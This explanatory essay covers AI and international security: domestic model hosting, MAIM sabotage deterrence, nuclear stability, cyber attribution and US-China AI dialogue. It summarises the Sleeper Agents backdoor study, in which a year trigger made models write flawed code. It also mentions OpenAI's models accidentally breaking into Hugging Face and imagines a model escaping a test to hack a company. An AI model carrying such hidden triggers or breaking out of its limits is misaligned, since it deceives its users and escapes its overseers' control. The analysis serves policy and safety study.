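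Providers may not know what their customers are doing, but they can still withdraw services from them. Israel's Unit 8200, one of the world's most capable intelligence services, built an important system on Microsoft's cloud. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that the unit had stored huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in Europe. Microsoft, which apparently learned of the system's purpose from journalists, investigated and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services the following month. It said its investigation had relied on its own business records and that it had not looked at the stored content.

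### What domestic hosting solves

A government that runs a model on its own disconnected machines can keep its questions hidden from the provider, which is a large improvement for translating and sorting secret documents. The United States does this for its agencies by putting American models on classified networks.

A government can host a model domestically without knowing what behaviour was trained into it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment isn't evidence that any published model contains something similar. But a ministry using Kimi or Llama would struggle to prove that its copy has no such hidden behaviour.

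If a foreign intelligence service knows which open model a ministry uses to screen documents, it can also download that model and test false reports on it until one is accepted, without the ministry noticing. With a closed model, the developer may see the attempts. The ministry can make such testing less useful by fine-tuning its copy, using several models and keeping its choices secret.

Even a domestic data centre may not keep the ministry's questions private. If an embassy sends them home over a connection with old encryption, foreign intelligence services can record the traffic.

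## Does the spread of models make relations between states less stable?

Strategists call relations between rivals stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War can still break out, but only if someone deliberately chooses it. The progress and spread of AI models could weaken this stability if they lead a government to fear that a rival is about to gain a permanent lead, blame the wrong country for a cyberattack, or lose confidence in its nuclear forces. There is very little direct evidence that any of this has happened, and much of the debate relies on comparisons with nuclear weapons.

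### Deterrence by sabotage

One influential theory holds that a state trying to dominate others through AI would provoke them into sabotaging the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the theory and answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

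The theory concerns artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, so a developer with a small lead would pull far ahead. Other states could not trust a promise to use such power peacefully. They would also be in danger if the developer lost control of its AI.

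Rivals would therefore have a reason to disrupt the project, and they could probably do it. Frontier data centres are hard to hide, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A rival could begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and eventually missiles. A government that expected this would supposedly give up its bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it from leading to war, they want governments to discuss what would provoke sabotage, allow inspections and avoid drastic steps to shield their AI projects. They also want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other hostile groups.

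Deterrence through MAIM conflicts with containing the spread of AI capabilities. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of security at AI companies, so that rivals can see what is happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But weak security would also make model weights easier to steal, which would spread the capabilities that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to contain.

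*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping advanced AI development much earlier, sets out the conditions for such a threat to work. The forbidden step must be impossible to skip, detectable by outsiders and something rivals can describe clearly in advance. The rivals must be able and willing to respond, and their response must harm the government they threaten more than the project would benefit it. That government must also weigh the harm against the benefit when it decides what to do.

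MIRI doubts that MAIM meets most of these conditions. A developer could automate a little more of its research each month without reaching a point that plainly justified an attack, and other states would struggle to follow its progress. Sabotage would also tend to delay a project rather than end it, because a developer can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

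Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. Suppose a government values success at G, expects sabotage to work with probability p, and would suffer a further loss S if it did. The government gains by going ahead if (1 − p)G > pS. If G is ten times S, sabotage has to be about 91% certain to work to deter it. If S is as large as G, a 50% chance is enough. So to deter the government, sabotage must either be nearly certain to work or come with a threat of much greater harm, which begins to look like an ordinary threat of war.

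Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage could be useful even if it failed to deter, because it would slow a reckless project and force the developer to spend money on protection. They also point out that vague threats can work. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, since the sabotage is meant to stop a project, not to punish an attack.

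That last reply is only partly right. An unexplained failure would slow an American developer whoever caused it, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. If the attack is anonymous, the rival can't tell whose line it crossed, and the developer might even mistake the attack for a bug.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the theory. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He gives a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would respond by backing down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives the theory about a 25% chance of being right. Raising or lowering each guess by ten percentage points gives a range of 15% to 39%. The figures are one researcher's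 judgements, but they show how a theory can be probably wrong even if each of its three steps is fairly plausible.

The spread of models may weaken the case for sabotage. Wildeford questions the theory of mutual sabotage in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Delaney have pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI development. China may prefer to let American developers make advances first and then copy them, in which case sabotaging an American project would also deprive China of something to copy. This reasoning would fail if automated research turned a lead of months into one that rivals could not close. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a state sabotaging a rival's frontier training run.

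Other researchers would rather make attacks pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks, which is nearly the opposite of leaving it exposed. Michael Mazarr, also writing for RAND, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance as well as resilience. An advantage of both proposals is that neither requires a government to attack a nuclear-armed rival.

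### Would more owners mean more caution?

Political scientists debated a similar question about nuclear weapons decades earlier. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz argued that a gradual increase in the number of nuclear states might make the world safer. He thought that nuclear war is so obviously disastrous that even reckless leaders become careful, and that a small force can deter a large power if some of it can survive an attack.

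Scott Sagan replied that organisations, not perfectly rational leaders, look after nuclear weapons, and that organisations make mistakes. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of American nuclear accidents, describes how a guard at a Minnesota base mistook a bear for a saboteur during the Cuban missile crisis and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them. More nuclear states would mean more such organisations, often with less money and experience.

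Waltz's argument mostly fails for AI models. A government can easily keep copies of a model's weights in ten places, but copies that survive an attack are no threat by themselves. To retaliate, the government would need to know of unfixed flaws in the attacker's networks, and it couldn't prove it had found any without prompting the attacker to fix them. Nobody can be sure beforehand how much damage a cyberattack will do, so the prospect of one is less sobering than the prospect of losing a city. The spread is also not gradual, because every government can download an open-weight model on the same day.

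Sagan's argument carries over much better. In 2017 Russian military hackers released malware called NotPetya against Ukraine. It accidentally spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was also an accident. If each state that used such tools had a 1% chance of a serious accident every year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one accident in a year would be 2% with two states and 26% with thirty. But NotPetya did not start a war between Russia and the other countries it hit. Many such accidents would be expensive and unpleasant, but they would not necessarily bring states close to war.

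### Acting before a lead closes

A temporary lead can tempt both sides to act. The state that is behind may want to strike before the lead becomes permanent, and the leading state may want to use its advantage before it disappears.

Several essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discuss the danger of a strike by the state that is behind in the race. Karl Mueller stresses that its leaders would act on what they believed about the technology, even if they were wrong. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Both would worry about fast progress made in secret.

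James Fearon's essay gives the best reason to doubt that leaders should panic. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it or make it give up its nuclear weapons. A large lead in AI would probably not change this, since a state that can destroy some of its enemy's cities can resist demands to give up anything vital. If Fearon is right, China would not face conquest just because an American company reached superintelligence first, though its leaders might still believe it would.

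History partly supports the view that an attack over AI is unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran did not have nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007, when Israel bombed their reactors. In the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme and decided against it. Attacking AI projects in the United States or China would be far more dangerous than any of these operations.

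The leader is more tempted to act early in espionage, because the software flaws it has found lose their value as defenders fix them. But a spy who wants to keep reading a ministry's email avoids damaging its computers, so the likely result is more spying, though not necessarily more conflict. No public evidence shows that any government has attacked another because it was about to lose its lead in AI.

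### Who did it?

Great skill used to suggest that a state was behind an intrusion. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If they had run an open model on their own machines instead, foreign investigators might have taken them for a government team.

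A mistake like this matters most during a crisis. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks, and some officials suspected Baghdad. The hackers were two teenagers in California and an Israeli accomplice. Open models increase both the number of amateurs who could cause such a scare and the number of states that could plausibly be responsible.

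Still, criminals and spies have shared hacking software for years, and investigators have never relied on software alone to identify them. Governments also look at hackers' servers, targets and habits, and sometimes use informants. When Russian hackers disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics with malware made to look North Korean, researchers noticed the deception within weeks. Models could make false clues easier to produce, but they could also help investigators compare far more evidence. It is unclear which effect will be larger.

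Slow attribution can also calm a dispute, because a government that isn't sure whom to blame may wait. There seems to be no public case of a wrongly attributed cyberattack leading to military action. The danger is probably greatest if an attack comes when two states are already close to fighting and one of them thinks waiting is too risky.

### Nuclear forces

Two nuclear powers deter each other best when each has a secure second-strike force, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers, or disable the systems that carry launch orders. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds reasonable arguments on both sides and not enough evidence to settle them.

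As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first goes to sea. Horowitz describes practical obstacles: underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, covering an ocean would take enormous numbers of sensors, and a mobile launcher can move while a missile is on its way.

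Fearon adds that nobody could test a disarming strike in advance. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, independently, its chance of destroying all of them would be only about 37%. With a 95% chance for each weapon, it would be below 1%. A cyberattack on the command system is more worrying, because it might stop all 100 at once. But the attacker would have to trust a method it had never tried on the real system, and would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side restored control.

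Fearon expects nuclear states to protect their communications by isolating the systems and combining strong encryption with random codes on paper. He wrote this before the December 2026 discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses, which make relying on encryption alone look less safe. No public evidence links those weaknesses to nuclear command, and properly used random codes on paper would not depend on the same mathematics.

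Some of the best evidence on how people might behave comes from a war game with 580 players, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. Some players received a cyber exploit against the other side's nuclear command, and some were told that their own command was vulnerable. Fear of this vulnerability did not lead players to use nuclear weapons early. Overconfidence in the exploit was more dangerous, because it encouraged bolder attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Some vulnerable teams also gave commanders advance authority to launch or relied more on automation. Players in a game may take more risks than real leaders would, but the result suggests that a state with a new model could be more dangerous than the state that fears it.

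Horowitz argues that states will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems if they are confident that their weapons would survive an attack. France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about using nuclear weapons. Horowitz's argument suggests that a state with a small arsenal has more reason to hand launch authority to local commanders or speed up its warning system, particularly if it thinks a rival's unreleased model can find flaws in its command network, but no known event confirms this. The spread of open models probably matters less here than the progress of the leading states, because a disarming strike requires satellites, sonar and missiles, which open models do not provide.

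### Could a small state coerce a great power?

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that new technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, and that their spread to more states complicates mutual deterrence. AI may well let more states steal from or disrupt a great power. But breaking into a simulated company network, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in British tests, is much easier than cutting off a country's electricity for weeks.

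A small state that caused such damage could expect severe retaliation if the victim identified it. Fearon worries more about individuals and groups. They often have no territory to lose, and AI might help them make biological or chemical weapons. Great powers share an interest in preventing this, though they would find it hard to restrict dangerous research without restricting useful medicine.

Many scholars doubt that hacking gives even powerful states much ability to coerce others. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argued that the damage is usually temporary, so it achieves little unless the attacker can follow it with military force. A hacker who makes a specific threat also helps the victim find and fix the vulnerability, while one who stays anonymous can't easily make demands. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied cyber operations between rival states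 from 2000 to 2014 and found in *Cyber Strategy* (2018) that only about one in twenty led to a concession. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov found that cyberattacks had no clear effect on the fighting in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016.

All this evidence predates generative models that can carry out intrusions. Gartzke's argument should still hold, because finding flaws faster with a model doesn't make the damage last longer or the threat easier to communicate. But scale could make a difference, because an attacker that had to choose between ten targets in 2014 might now hit thousands at once, and a victim that could repair one hospital network in a week might need months to repair them all. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to US infrastructure so they could disrupt it in a crisis. Such access might be more useful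 for slowing an enemy in a war than for winning concessions in peacetime.

A count of concessions also leaves out much of what states want from hacking. Richard Harknett and Max Smeets argue in *Cyber Campaigns and Strategic Outcomes* (2020) that many small thefts can add up to a shift in power without any state making a threat. A state with the best models might steal designs, learn its rivals' negotiating positions and see their troops preparing to move. This would give it a large advantage even if no government ever made it a concession.

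### How Washington and Beijing see each other

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. In the journal of China's internet regulator, he warned that some countries could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this threatened China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. Martin notes that Chen did not mention China's own hacking, though leaked documents appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

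Chen listed the threat to "political security" first among his six risks, ahead of hacking. By this he meant hostile groups using AI to spread rumours and stir up unrest. American officials tend to worry more about armed forces and spies. In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. In its letter to Anthropic a year later, the Commerce Department cited a rule about foreign military-intelligence users. Each government treats the other's commercial models as potential weapons. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so Beijing can present itself as the more generous side. Chen called AI an "international public good".

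The two governments have started to talk about AI despite this. Roytburg (2026) reported on 24 September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that they had just held their first AI dialogue, while President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. After the September dialogue, Trump and Xi met in Washington. The White House said they had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, but Beijing did not immediately comment (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). ABC News reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

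*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. In mid-November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert.

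Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements released afterwards. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024, that humans would control the use of nuclear weapons.

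An incident channel could still be useful without a treaty. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into an American company, Beijing could say so before Washington concluded that it was under attack. The channel would help less if someone in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack American hospitals. Beijing could truthfully deny responsibility, but it might be unable to find out who was responsible, and Washington could not easily verify the denial.
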